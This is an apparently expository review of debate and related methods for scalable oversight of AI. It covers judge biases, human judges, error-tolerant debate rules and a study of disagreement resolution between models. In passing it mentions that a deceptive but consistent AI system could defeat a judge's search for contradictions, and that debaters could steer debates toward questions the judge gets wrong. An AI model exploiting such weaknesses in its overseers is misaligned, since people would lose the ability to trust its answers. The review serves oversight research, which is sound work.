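In sequential debates, the judge favoured the second speaker. Each pairing produced 290 debates, so the second speaker should have won about 145, but in five of the six pairings it won far more than chance would explain. The judge therefore failed the speaking-order check, though simple bias may not be the reason. The second speaker makes the final argument, which nobody can reply to, and this may make its case look stronger than it is. In simultaneous debates, the researchers could swap the order in which the judge read the arguments and average the results.

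They compared debaters using Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should beat the second with probability

1 / [1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)].

In simultaneous debates, o3 had a rating of 111, Claude Sonnet 4 had 13, GPT-4o had −35 and Gemini had −88. o3's 199-point lead over Gemini corresponds to a 76% chance of beating it. Carro and colleagues also rated each model separately for defending its own stance and for arguing against it. All four did better defending their own stance, in both debate and consultancy.

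They take this as support for the premise that lying convincingly is hard. Another possible explanation is that the debaters' stances often matched the judge's, since companies train their models on similar text and teach them similar norms. Most models will oppose taking the bribe, so a model arguing against it is usually defending both its own stance and the judge's. Having each model argue both sides does not solve the problem, because the judge would still tend to favor the popular side, whichever model defends it. A better test would use only dilemmas on which the two debaters' own stances differ, and check whether a given side wins more often when it matches the stance of the model defending it.

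The debaters' prompts may have added to the effect, because they described the imaginary judge, whose outlook conflicted with the model's stance. A model arguing against its own stance could therefore write for a sympathetic, perhaps vindictive, listener, and such an argument might not persuade a judge trying to be objective.

In a separate comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5-chat read pairs of arguments by the same model on the same dilemma, one for the model's own stance and one against it, without being told which was which. It rated the arguments against the model's own stance as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence (all p < 0.0001). This is surprising because the models won more often when they argued for their own stance.

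Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes people more mental effort than telling the truth and leads to more elaborate stories, whose detail readers may mistake for quality. They are unsure how far this applies to AI systems. A simpler possibility is that the unpopular side needs more elaborate arguments. Someone defending the bribe has to be inventive, while the opponent only has to say that judges must not take money. GPT-5 may have been rating how ingenious the arguments were, which doesn't necessarily make their conclusions more believable.

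### Why the judge kept choosing the same side

Claude 3.5 Haiku usually chose the same side of a dilemma, regardless of who was arguing. The table gives the average share of verdicts that went to whichever side won more often. That share cannot fall below 50%, and chance pushes it higher when there are few verdicts, so the last column shows the share expected if the judge had decided by coin toss.

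| Format | Verdicts per dilemma | Share for the more frequent side | Share expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous debate | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |
| Sequential debate | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |

Compared with chance, debate therefore produced much steadier verdicts than consultancy, partly because the judge heard both sides in each debate but only one from each consultant. Four of the eight consultants on each dilemma argued for each side, so a judge who always believed the consultant would have split its verdicts evenly. The average of 77.7% implies that consultants who opposed the judge's usual answer won at most about 45% of the time. The figure for sequential debates is a little inflated because some of them repeated the same line-up on the same sides.

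Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs probably played a substantial role. The judge may have had fixed opinions that no argument could easily change. But on many dilemmas one side may simply have had a much better case, and a good judge should then choose it almost every time. A rough model shows why the figures cannot decide between these explanations. If *P*(A) is the probability that the judge chooses side A, and *P*(B) the probability that it chooses side B, then

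log[*P*(A) / *P*(B)] = *b* + *s* + *d*,

where *b* is the judge's leaning towards A before the debate, *s* is how much stronger the case for A is, and *d* is the advantage that side A gets from a more skilful debater or a better speaking position. Repeating a debate with different debaters changes only *d*. An agreement rate of 85% shows that *b* and *s* together usually outweigh *d*, but not how much each contributes.

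Which model argued a side still made some difference to the verdict. In simultaneous debates, every pair of models argued both sides, so each model would have won half its debates if verdicts had depended only on the side. But o3 won 61% of its debates against Claude Sonnet 4, 69% against GPT-4o and 80% against Gemini. In this format, no side won all 24 verdicts on any dilemma.

The obvious way to separate *b* from *s* is to ask the judge for its opinion before the debate. Carro and colleagues asked the debaters for their opinions beforehand, but not the judge. The judge's early answer would show whether debates ever changed its opinion, but it would not fully separate *b* from *s*, because the judge may already have thought of the best arguments.

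Choosing questions that divide people also helps, because one side is then less likely to have an obviously better case. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) collected questions without a consensus, including dilemmas on which no more than 70% of people had given the same answer. In one, a virus threatens to paralyse four patients, and bone marrow from a fifth could save them, but the procedure would paralyse the donor. The paper tested five models and explicitly allowed neutral answers and ties. The models were often neutral when they answered directly, but much more likely to take a side when they judged arguments or debates. Judges in the debates tended to keep their initial stance whichever models were debating. This is better evidence for fixed leanings than the 85% figure, though people can be evenly divided when one side has the better arguments.

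A third approach keeps the judge and makes one side argue badly. Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis (2024), in *Bias in the Mirror*, had two copies of a model debate political and moral questions while a third copy rated its own opinion before and after, on a scale from −10 to 10. In some debates, they told the copy defending the model's original opinion to stammer and give poor arguments. These lopsided debates usually shifted opinions more than fair ones did, and fair debates often strengthened the original view. Argument quality therefore had some influence, with exceptions such as GPT-4, whose opinions on social issues shifted more after fair debates.

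Researchers can also change the judge and keep the arguments as similar as possible. Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues came close to this with four open-weight models in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026). They recorded each model's position on a political proposition and then had simulated speakers try to persuade the model over five turns. Speakers with different politics defended the same positions for different reasons. For example, a left-wing speaker might oppose a tax rise because it burdens workers, while a right-wing speaker might oppose it as state overreach. The table shows how often the models endorsed the speaker's argument at the end.

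| Position defended | Left-wing speaker | Radical-right speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive | 80.1% | 45.9% |
| Conservative | 37.0% | 10.8% |

The models were more receptive to progressive conclusions. They were also more receptive to left-wing reasons than to right-wing reasons for the same conclusion. The gap between left-wing and ordinary right-wing speakers was 13.6 percentage points after allowing for differences such as the model's starting position and the speaker's apparent expertise. Unlike in a pure version of the résumé test, the speakers gave different reasons, some of which may have been better.

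Elbouanani and colleagues then trained copies of the model Qwen3-8B on articles about the same subjects from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI produces with AI. The copy trained on Wikipedia endorsed left-wing speakers 13.1 points more often than right-wing ones, while the copy trained on Grokipedia endorsed left-wing speakers 1.2 points less often. The speakers' profiles and the procedure were the same for both, so the difference must have come from the training of the model the speakers were trying to persuade. In the equation, this changed *b* and left *s* roughly the same. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, shifted in the same direction but by less.

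This is the clearest evidence that an AI judge's leanings can change how it responds to political arguments. It does not show how much those leanings mattered in the moral dilemmas, where some answers were far more one-sided. An experiment that combined these methods could take debates on dilemmas that divide people and give the same transcripts to judges trained to lean in opposite directions. If both judges chose the same side, it would probably be because of the arguments, whereas if each kept its own side, the debate would have had little effect on the verdict.

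### People as judges of moral debates

An AI judge's verdicts do not reliably predict how people would judge. Elbouanani and colleagues also showed their models both sides of debates from Debate.org, and the models picked the winner of the human vote in 56.9% of cases, not much better than chance. However, ideology strongly influenced the human voters.

There seems to be no published experiment in which people judged AI debates about moral dilemmas. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a later study by Carro's group, used human judges but gave them scientific questions with known answers. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) uses everyday disputes from an online forum, but AI systems both discuss them and reach the verdicts. The systems can at least decide that nobody was to blame or that they need more information.

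Several studies have tested something similar with human participants. People in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) read advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five. The advice influenced their judgements whether or not it came with reasons. Each person heard from one adviser, as in consultancy, but the result is worrying for debate too. If people follow moral advice that comes without reasons, a change in their verdict does not show that they were weighing arguments. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) also used a single source. Older people judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which someone must die to save five others, before and after reading an AI system's arguments against their first answer.

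In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people argued about politics with an adversarial or collaborative AI partner, and nobody judged the argument from outside. In *Argumentative Experience*, people read AI debates on value-laden questions, including abortion bans, but did not have to give a verdict.

Rennard and colleagues ran the closest test, but it was very small. Twenty people from varied cultural backgrounds gave their opinions on 16 questions before and after reading AI debates about them. Their views on religion, race and the economy were fairly stable, and nobody's answer on abortion rights changed. Their views changed more on misinformation and on deliberately nonsensical claims, such as that drawing circles is healthier than drawing triangles.

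Twenty people are too few to show how often debate changes minds on abortion. The result is also ambiguous in the same way as the AI judge's consistent verdicts. These people may have already heard all the arguments and reached a considered view, in which case a short debate should not have changed their minds. Or they may have been unwilling to reconsider, whatever the debaters wrote. A researcher could begin to separate the two explanations by asking people in advance which claim, if a debater showed it to be false, would change their answer. The debate could then focus on that claim. Someone who accepted that the claim was false but kept their answer would either have misjudged what their view rested on or be unwilling to give it up.

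## Judges who trust the AI, and debate rules that tolerate judges' errors

A judge with no political or moral stake in a question may still favour an answer because an AI system gave it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. In a randomised experiment it cites, 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions, and those with more favourable attitudes to AI were less likely to correct its mistakes.

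Trust of this kind is another prior belief, and it can be reasonable. Suppose a judge has no idea which of two answers is right, but knows that an AI system gets 75% of such questions right. After seeing the system's answer, the judge should think it 75% likely to be correct. A judge who was 80% sure of the other answer should now be only 57% sure of it. But scalable oversight is meant to catch the system's mistakes, and whenever the system is wrong, even reasonable trust moves the judge towards the wrong answer.

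### Reading arguments for both answers

In most consultancy experiments, the adviser was wrong half the time, so judges gained nothing by trusting it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic adviser. The AI system gave its own answers instead of assigned ones, and the researchers told judges that it was usually but not always correct.

Their first experiment had 192 participants. Each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5, when asked directly, got exactly three of each person's four right. Participants gave a probability for each answer, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, then gave new probabilities. Half of them first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, as in double consultancy.

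Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but participants would have reached 75% by always adopting the model's answer (p = 0.007). Those who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, and the planned tests showed no benefit from the arguments. But on questions the model had got wrong, participants who had read both arguments were more accurate (p < 0.001). The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. It is compatible with the lack of an overall benefit because the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so an improvement of 16 points on those would raise overall accuracy by only four points.

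The arguments seem to have worked by reducing trust. The average shift towards the model's answer would take someone who started at 50% to 74% with the arguments and 83% without them. Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern with AI judges: having an opponent helped them most when the system defending its own answer was wrong.

Even so, participants rarely caught the model's mistakes. They answered correctly in only 72 of the 192 cases where its direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of those 72, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, or about a fifth of the 192, participants drew contradictions out of the model or worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a system that was wrong or deceptive but consistent.

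### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

The second experiment gave people more time and outside sources. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each one, they read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. Half the freelancers also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

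The list did not help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it (p = 0.19). Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to help a non-expert. Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer and were also right 73% of the time. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, but a group of ten is too small to show that working without the AI helped.

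After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This also happened in a second wave of 39 people, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. With that bonus and no side to defend, a lack of motivation does not easily explain the result. A judge may be willing to give up a favoured answer but still not notice that it is wrong.

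If the research was informative and people read it without bias, their confidence in wrong answers should have fallen on average. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became more confident in GPT-4's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. One question asked which of two Lojban sentences, differing by a single word, was the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4's explanation began with the words for "At the funeral, I", which were the same in both sentences. Checking those words could confirm that part of the explanation, but couldn't show which translation was better.

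Another explanation is that questions that mislead GPT-4 also have misleading search results. A study could test this by having a larger group research the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers and measuring whether their confidence in the wrong answers also rises.

### Gains from what people already knew

By contrast, in a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people talking to a language model answered questions better than either the people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on factual questions, longer ones went with worse answers. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly (p = 0.013). In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8 (p < 0.001).

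Many participants seem to have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, without anyone detecting an error. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions and guesses the rest, which gives 65% accuracy alone. The model is right 75% of the time, equally often on questions the person does and does not know. Together they score 30 + 0.75 × 70, or 82.5%. But this benefit disappears as models learn more. If a model with the same 75% accuracy already knows everything the person knows, all of its mistakes fall among the other questions, and the pair also scores 75%.

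The evidence for this account is indirect. Hard questions lead to longer conversations, so the same pattern could arise even if cross-examination helped. The reading-comprehension part of the 2022 experiment also showed no such relationship, and people still did better with the model there. Recchia and colleagues say their negative results apply only to the simple methods they tested. But they knew of no published experiment in which human judges had done better with an oversight method than with a modern AI adviser defending its own answer.

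### When both debaters are AI systems

People can also trust AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public on an identification task in which an AI system gave advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. A debate judge with the same tendency could reject the truth because an AI system was defending it.

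Debate partly protects against both errors because, if the debaters are copies of the same system, a judge's general trust or distrust of AI favours neither side. This protection fails when the judge knows or can guess what the system would say if asked directly, which Recchia and colleagues call implicit consultancy. In their example, a judge must decide whether a powerful system is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned with human goals. The judge knows the system's answer, and may have come to trust the system because it is so capable in other areas.

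Argument style can still sway a judge who favours neither debater, as it did by 8.6 points in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

### How a debate could survive wrong answers from its judge

Trust, allegiance and susceptibility to style all produce systematic errors. A judge who makes such an error will probably repeat it if asked the same question again, so averaging the judge's answers will not remove it. In a 2025 post for UK AISI, Hilton and Irving considered whether the rules of debate could be changed to tolerate such errors.

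The argument starts from an idealised computation, *M*, that could answer a hard question by consulting a human an enormous number of times. *M* keeps splitting the question until each part is simple enough for a person to judge, then combines the answers. Running all of *M* would be impractical, so debate is a shortcut. The debaters disagree about what *M* would conclude, narrow their disagreement to one small question, and ask the human only that question.

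A perfect debate can therefore do no better than *M* itself. If the human's wrong answers lead *M* to a bad conclusion, the debate will reach it too. The theory requires *M* to be safe when it consults a real, fallible human, *H*. *M* can handle random errors by repeating a question, but to handle systematic errors it has to reach its conclusion through different questions, which is much harder.

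Hilton and Irving therefore look for a debate that stays safe under a weaker assumption. The human may be wrong about some questions, and nobody needs to know which ones, as long as there are not too many:

Pr[*H*(*x*) is wrong] ≤ ε, for questions *x* drawn from a distribution μ.

One debater, Alice, tries to establish a claim, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Under the new rule, Bob can mark up to a fraction ε of the questions and replace the human's answers to them with whatever he likes. The human's mistakes don't exceed this limit, so if they make a false claim look true, Bob can correct them all. A true claim wins only if its support survives the worst changes Bob can make.

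In practice, Bob would need to say in advance how he would treat every possible question, but that list would be far too long to write. Hilton and Irving suggest freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start and asking it whether to reject each question as it comes up. Cliff returns to its original state after each answer, so it cannot adapt to the course of the debate. Random test questions would show whether it rejects too many. This resembles the cross-examination of copied debaters in OpenAI's experiments. Hilton and Irving acknowledge that Cliff might have to work out a great deal beforehand. They have no proof for debaters with limited computing power, though they expect some version of the result to hold.

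### A car ban in nine questions

Suppose the claim is that banning cars from a city centre would leave residents better off. Both sides agree to split it into nine yes-or-no questions of fact, each worded so that "yes" favours the ban, and to accept the claim if at least five answers are yes. Six are uncontroversial, such as whether the buses have room for more passengers and whether ambulances could still get through. The other three are whether shops would keep their trade, whether low-paid workers would be hit no harder than others, and whether a similar ban succeeded elsewhere. Local parties have campaigned on these three, so they touch on the judge's political allegiance.

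The debaters assume that the judge will get at most two of the nine answers wrong, so Bob may change two answers. Alice then needs seven yes answers from the judge. If at most two of those are mistaken, at least five are correct, so the claim should stand even if nobody finds the mistakes.

| Correct yes answers | Judge's errors | Judge's yes answers | After Bob changes two | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
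| 4 | One, in favour of the ban | 5 | 3 | False claim fails |
| 8 | One, against the ban | 7 | 5 | True claim stands |
| 4, all on uncontroversial questions | Three, from a judge whose party supports the ban | 7 | 5 | False claim stands |
| 8, including the three partisan questions | Three, from a judge whose party opposes the ban | 5 | 3 | True claim fails |

The rule works in the first two cases and fails in the last two, where the judge makes more mistakes than the debaters allowed for. Letting Bob change three answers would fix the third case, since the false claim would end with four yes answers. But the true claim in the second case would then fail, because Alice would need eight yes answers. Allowing for more mistakes prevents false claims from winning but leaves more true ones unproved.

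### Arguments that do not hang on one answer

Other theorists have focused on how Alice splits up her claim. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules under which she lists the smaller claims and says which are true. Bob can either pick one to pursue or show that the conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them. If he shows this, Alice loses immediately.

In their example, a conclusion needs the support of a majority of 99 published papers. If Alice says that 66 papers support it and the conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 don't support it, so Bob has about a one in four chance of finding one by checking a paper at random. If she says that exactly 50 support it, one bad paper is enough to overturn the conclusion, and a random check has only a one in 50 chance of finding it. Bob can object that this argument is too fragile.

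In longer debates, Alice splits the claim Bob chose, then splits one of those smaller claims, and so on. If Bob has a one in four chance of success at each of three levels, he catches a false claim in at least one debate out of 64 on average. Repeating the debate 300 times would catch it more than 99% of the time, while a full check would cover 99³, or about 970,000, small claims. Bob does not need to know which claim is false, so these rules address the obfuscated arguments that defeated earlier ones. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) had already required similarly stable arguments, but its guarantee held only on average over many questions. Under the newer rules, honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does, so the result does not depend on cooperative debaters.

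Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use a single AI system because they doubt that one of two debaters will always be truthful. They rely on robust computations, whose results stay the same when a small fraction of the human answers change. If the AI would have to misreport more than 5% of those answers to change a result, checking 60 answers at random would expose such an attempt about 95% of the time. They argue that robustness is a natural requirement, since human judgement is already unreliable and a result that a few mistakes could reverse would mean little.

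Both proposals treat the human's answer as correct, so neither detects a judge's mistake on the small question the judge finally answers. Li and colleagues' rules compare Alice's answer with the judge's, and Chen and colleagues' checks compare the AI system's report of a human answer with what the human says. If a partisan judge wrongly thinks the car ban would ruin the shops, an honest Alice who says otherwise loses whenever the debate ends on that question. Stable arguments limit how much one such answer can affect the conclusion, but they offer little protection against many errors in the same direction.

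### Errors that all lean one way

These rules tolerate partisan errors poorly because the errors favour the same side. If a judge made three mistakes about the car ban, two in favour and one against, the count would be off by only one, but if all three favoured the same side, it would be off by three.

Chen and colleagues suggest making a computation more robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. A majority vote removes independent mistakes, but if most of the judges make the same mistake about the shops, the vote preserves it.

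Another difficulty is choosing μ, the distribution of questions used to measure errors. A judge might be wrong on only 2% of the questions people normally ask, because few of those are political, and still be wrong on three of the nine about the car ban. Debaters who want to win have a reason to steer the debate towards questions the judge gets wrong. Hilton and Irving warn that trained debaters could concentrate on strange questions that fall almost entirely within the small fraction people get wrong. We could not then trust the debate just because the judge has a low error rate on ordinary questions.

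Measuring Bob's allowance on ordinary questions would also hurt Alice. Far fewer than 2% of the questions people ask are about car bans, so Bob could change every relevant answer and she could never prove anything about the ban. A commenter on the post raised this objection using the computer science question of whether a given program ever stops running, and also asked how anyone could measure ε on questions with no answer key. The reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give more accurate answers, which would help estimate ε. On partisan questions, this would help only if the team did not share the judge's allegiance.

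Some parts of the car ban question have no correct answer to compare with the judge's. The nine questions were factual, but the rule for combining their answers gives ambulance access the same weight as the income of low-paid workers. Li and colleagues assume that all parties accept this rule before the debate begins, but on a value-laden question, the rule may be what people disagree about.

### Avoiding, rewording or reporting

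Hilton and Irving's assumption is meant for errors whose location is unknown. They hope other methods can deal with errors whose location is known. Partisan errors are often of this second kind, since an opinion poll could show in advance which of the nine questions divide the parties.

One option is to avoid the three partisan questions. Whatever their answers, the claim stands if the judge answers yes to at least five of the six uncontroversial questions, and fails if the judge answers yes to at most one. With two, three or four yes answers, the result depends on the partisan questions, and leaving them out would change the claim, without saying so, to one about a ban whose effects on shops and workers do not matter.

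Another option is to disguise the subject of a question, as Kahan and colleagues did when they presented their table as a skin cream trial instead of a gun ban study. A judge could read the figures on shops' takings without knowing which policy they came from, and the debaters could explain their significance afterwards. This would work only for questions that the judge can answer without knowing the subject.

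Similar precautions might reduce misplaced trust in AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on questions an AI system had low confidence in answering. Seeing the system's two leading answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the system was right (p = 0.006). When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. This imbalance did not appear when people answered parts of the question without seeing the system's answers. A debate judge could also answer parts of the question before learning which conclusion the AI system favours.

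When neither approach works, the debate can end with a report of the disagreement. Judges from both parties could answer the same nine questions, and the report would show which answers differed and whether those differences changed the result. A vote by a politically balanced panel might cancel out opposing biases, but it would also hide where they were. For the car ban, the report might show that both camps accept the evidence on buses and ambulances, and that the result depends on whether shops would lose trade. Better evidence about shops could then settle the dispute. If both camps agreed on all nine answers and still disagreed about the ban, they would be giving the answers different weights, and correcting the judges' factual errors would not produce a common verdict.

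## AI debaters told to resolve their disagreement

In most of the debates described so far, neither side could concede, so the judge had to choose between them. Another approach lets the AI systems change their answers and asks them to settle the dispute before the judge decides. The idea comes from techniques that people use, with mixed success, to resolve their own disagreements.

### Double Crux

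The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a technique called Double Crux. Suppose two people disagree about whether middle school students should wear uniforms. They look for a second statement they disagree about, one that would change either person's mind about uniforms if that person turned out to be wrong about it. CFAR's example is that uniforms smooth out class distinctions, because rich and poor students can no longer judge each other by their clothes. This statement is a double crux if the supporter would give up on uniforms on learning that it was false, and the opponent would accept them on learning that it was true. Finding a double crux doesn't settle the dispute, but it lets the two people agree on what evidence would settle it.

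To find a shared crux, the two participants define their terms and replace general claims with specific cases. Each then lists their cruxes before seeing the other's list. When they find a match, they imagine it settled each way to check that the answer would change their minds. If the crux is too vague to investigate, they look for a crux of the crux. CFAR contrasts this with ordinary argument, in which people protect their beliefs by hiding how they are structured and waste time attacking points that would never change the other person's mind.

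Comparing confidence levels can help test whether a supposed crux is real. Someone who would abandon a belief if the crux were false cannot consistently be more confident in the belief than in the crux. If a parent is 90% sure that students should wear uniforms but only 70% sure that uniforms hide class differences, the parent must have other reasons for the belief. Many opinions rest on several reasons, none of them decisive. In such cases, CFAR advises people to say so and carry on with whatever seems most useful.

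There seem to be no controlled experiments on Double Crux. Its support comes mostly from the experience of people who have taught or tried it, and Sabien labels it "Preliminary/tentative" in *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook. It is also demanding, because users must be curious, assume good faith and accept that they may be the ones who are wrong.

### Rival researchers who share an experiment

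Scientists have a more formal version called adversarial collaboration, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted. The University of Pennsylvania's Adversarial Collaboration Project gives his three rules. The rivals must describe each other's positions fairly, design a test that both accept as fair and capable of changing their minds, and publish the results together whoever wins. Kahneman tried this with Ralph Hertwig, who thought some apparent errors in judging probability arose because people understood "and" differently from the experimenters. According to the Alignment Forum's entry on *adversarial collaboration*, Barbara Mellers was the arbiter, and the three recommended that rivals discuss in advance which results would change their minds.

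Such projects often show that each side was right about something. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes one between Kahneman and Matthew Killingsworth, who disagreed about whether happiness stops rising above a certain income. They found that happiness stopped rising at around $100,000 for the least happy 15% of people and kept rising for most others. Kahneman's first attempt, with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, never resolved their disagreement because both could explain away the results.

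Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 projects for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Nobody thought the results had favoured their opponent, and five complained that their opponent had not changed their views enough. Isch and colleagues knew of no project in which one side had openly admitted thorough defeat. Still, 27 of the 29 said they would do it again, and most rated the work above their other research. These figures probably make the method look better than it is, since nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied.

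In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture about these projects, Kahneman concluded that "People don't change their minds." AI systems have no careers or reputations to protect, so they might concede more easily, but they might also concede when they are right.

### Two models look for the crux

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, adapted these ideas to AI systems. Two models answer a question separately. If they disagree, each reads the other's answer and reasoning, lists every point of conflict, and assesses which side has the stronger argument on each. Each model then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high. They repeat this for up to five rounds, stopping as soon as their answers match. A weaker model, the judge, then reads both final positions and chooses an answer, which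 can differ from one the two models agreed on.

The exchange can end in three ways:

- **Truth consensus:** both models hold the right answer.
- **Agreement trap:** both hold the same wrong answer.
- **Disagreement collapse:** they still disagree when the rounds run out.

One published exchange came close to an agreement trap. The question was which intermediate result helps to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once. The answer is 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. Claude Sonnet 4 found this, while GPT-4o chose 6 and relied on 3 × 7 + 3 = 24, which leaves out a 7. The models swapped answers in the first round and swapped back in the second. In the third, GPT-4o switched to 3/7 again, but Claude kept its answer and pointed out that GPT-4o's calculation used only three of the four numbers. Neither model had raised this decisive point before. If Claude had switched in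 the first round and GPT-4o had not, the exchange would have ended with both models agreeing on 6. In a debate on the same puzzle, where neither side could switch, Claude raised the same objection and won.

### How the judge's accuracy adds up

The judge can be right in two main ways. Either the models agree on the truth and the judge accepts their answer, or they still disagree and the judge picks the right side. In symbols,

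accuracy ≈ *aT* + *sqD*.

Here *T* is the probability that the models agree on the truth, and *D* is the probability that they still disagree. The judge accepts an agreed answer with probability *a*. When the models disagree, the judge chooses one of their two answers with probability *s*, and that choice is right with probability *q*. Agreement on an error adds almost nothing to the judge's accuracy, because the judge would have to reject the agreed answer and find the right one alone.

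Suppose that 60% of exchanges end in agreement on the truth, 30% in agreement on an error and 10% in disagreement. The judge accepts 99% of agreed answers, always chooses one of the two answers when the models disagree, and is right in 60% of those cases. The judge's accuracy is then

0.99 × 0.60 + 1 × 0.60 × 0.10 = 65.4%.

With a judge who picks the right side 90% of the time instead of 60%, accuracy rises only to 68.4%. In a debate where nobody can concede, every case ends in disagreement and goes to the judge, so the same improvement would raise accuracy from 60% to 90%.

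Jiang and colleagues derive three theorems from this model. One is that advice can be guaranteed to help only if at least one adviser is more capable than the judge. Otherwise, two poor advisers might settle on the answer one of them happened to give, and a judge who accepted it could do worse than by deciding alone. Another is that when the models usually agree, as in the example, accuracy depends mainly on the models and hardly at all on the judge.

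The third theorem is the most ambitious. It says that resolving disagreements is at least as accurate as debate if the judge is weak enough and the models are well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. The proof measures calibration by the average of

(*z* − *p*)²,

where *p* is the probability a model gives to the correct answer, and *z* is 1 if the model then chooses that answer and 0 if it does not. It claims that a model with a low score rarely chooses wrongly. But a model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0, and therefore chooses the wrong one, has a perfect score. The proof shows that such models act on their beliefs, not that their beliefs are true. Comparing *p* with 1 instead of with *z* would repair it, but a low score would then mean that the models already believed the right answer by the end, which is most of what the theorem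 was supposed to establish.

### Better than debate, but not always better than one model

The case for the method rests on an experiment by Jiang and colleagues. They took multiple-choice questions from three sets of expert-level problems (GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam) and kept 620 on which the two models in a pair had disagreed and exactly one was right. The pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The main judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, so there were 12 combinations of pair, judge and question set.

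| Average accuracy | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better model of the pair, alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations, and the lead was statistically significant in eight of them. But debate was a weak baseline. Picking one of the two models' answers at random would have been right half the time, and debate did worse than that in seven combinations. Either the judges often chose an answer that neither debater had proposed, or the debates misled them. The debaters also submitted their first drafts, whereas Khan and colleagues' strongest debaters submitted the most persuasive of sixteen drafts.

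Double consultancy, where the models never replied to each other, also beat debate on average. More than half of the 12.9-point gap between the two main methods comes from debate doing worse than no interaction. The remaining five points are a better estimate of what the models gained by working together, and all of that gain came from GLM and Kimi. For GPT-4o and Claude, the judge did better when the models never interacted than when they worked together.

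Following the better model in each pair would have been even simpler, and that model was right 64.6% of the time. This requires knowing which model is better, but tests on questions with known answers could often show that. GLM and Kimi were the only pair that did better together than their better model did alone, and the gain was less than three points.

A second experiment was more favourable to disagreement resolution. Jiang and colleagues removed questions at random until each model in a pair had started with the right answer about half of the time, so following either one would score about 50%. Disagreement resolution averaged about 59%, compared with 42% for debate, and led in 11 of 12 combinations. So the exchanges often improved accuracy by more than the better model's head start could explain. The exception was GPT-4o and Claude on Humanity's Last Exam, where accuracy was only about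 35% and the wrong answer seems to have been more attractive.

Disagreement resolution lost its advantage over debate when the judges were stronger. For GPT-4o and Claude, Jiang and colleagues ranked three judges, including GPT-4, by how well they answered each set of questions alone. Disagreement resolution led by 6.3 points with the weakest judge, but debate led by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the other two. The researchers suggest that stronger judges can learn something from the conflict. If so, the choice between the methods depends on whether the judge can follow the argument. None of the judges was human, and none had a reason to prefer either answer.

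### When the models agree on an error

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the debaters' agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. This was sensible, since it could answer only about a fifth of the questions alone. But it meant that the judge was hardly checking anything and the debaters were in effect making the decision.

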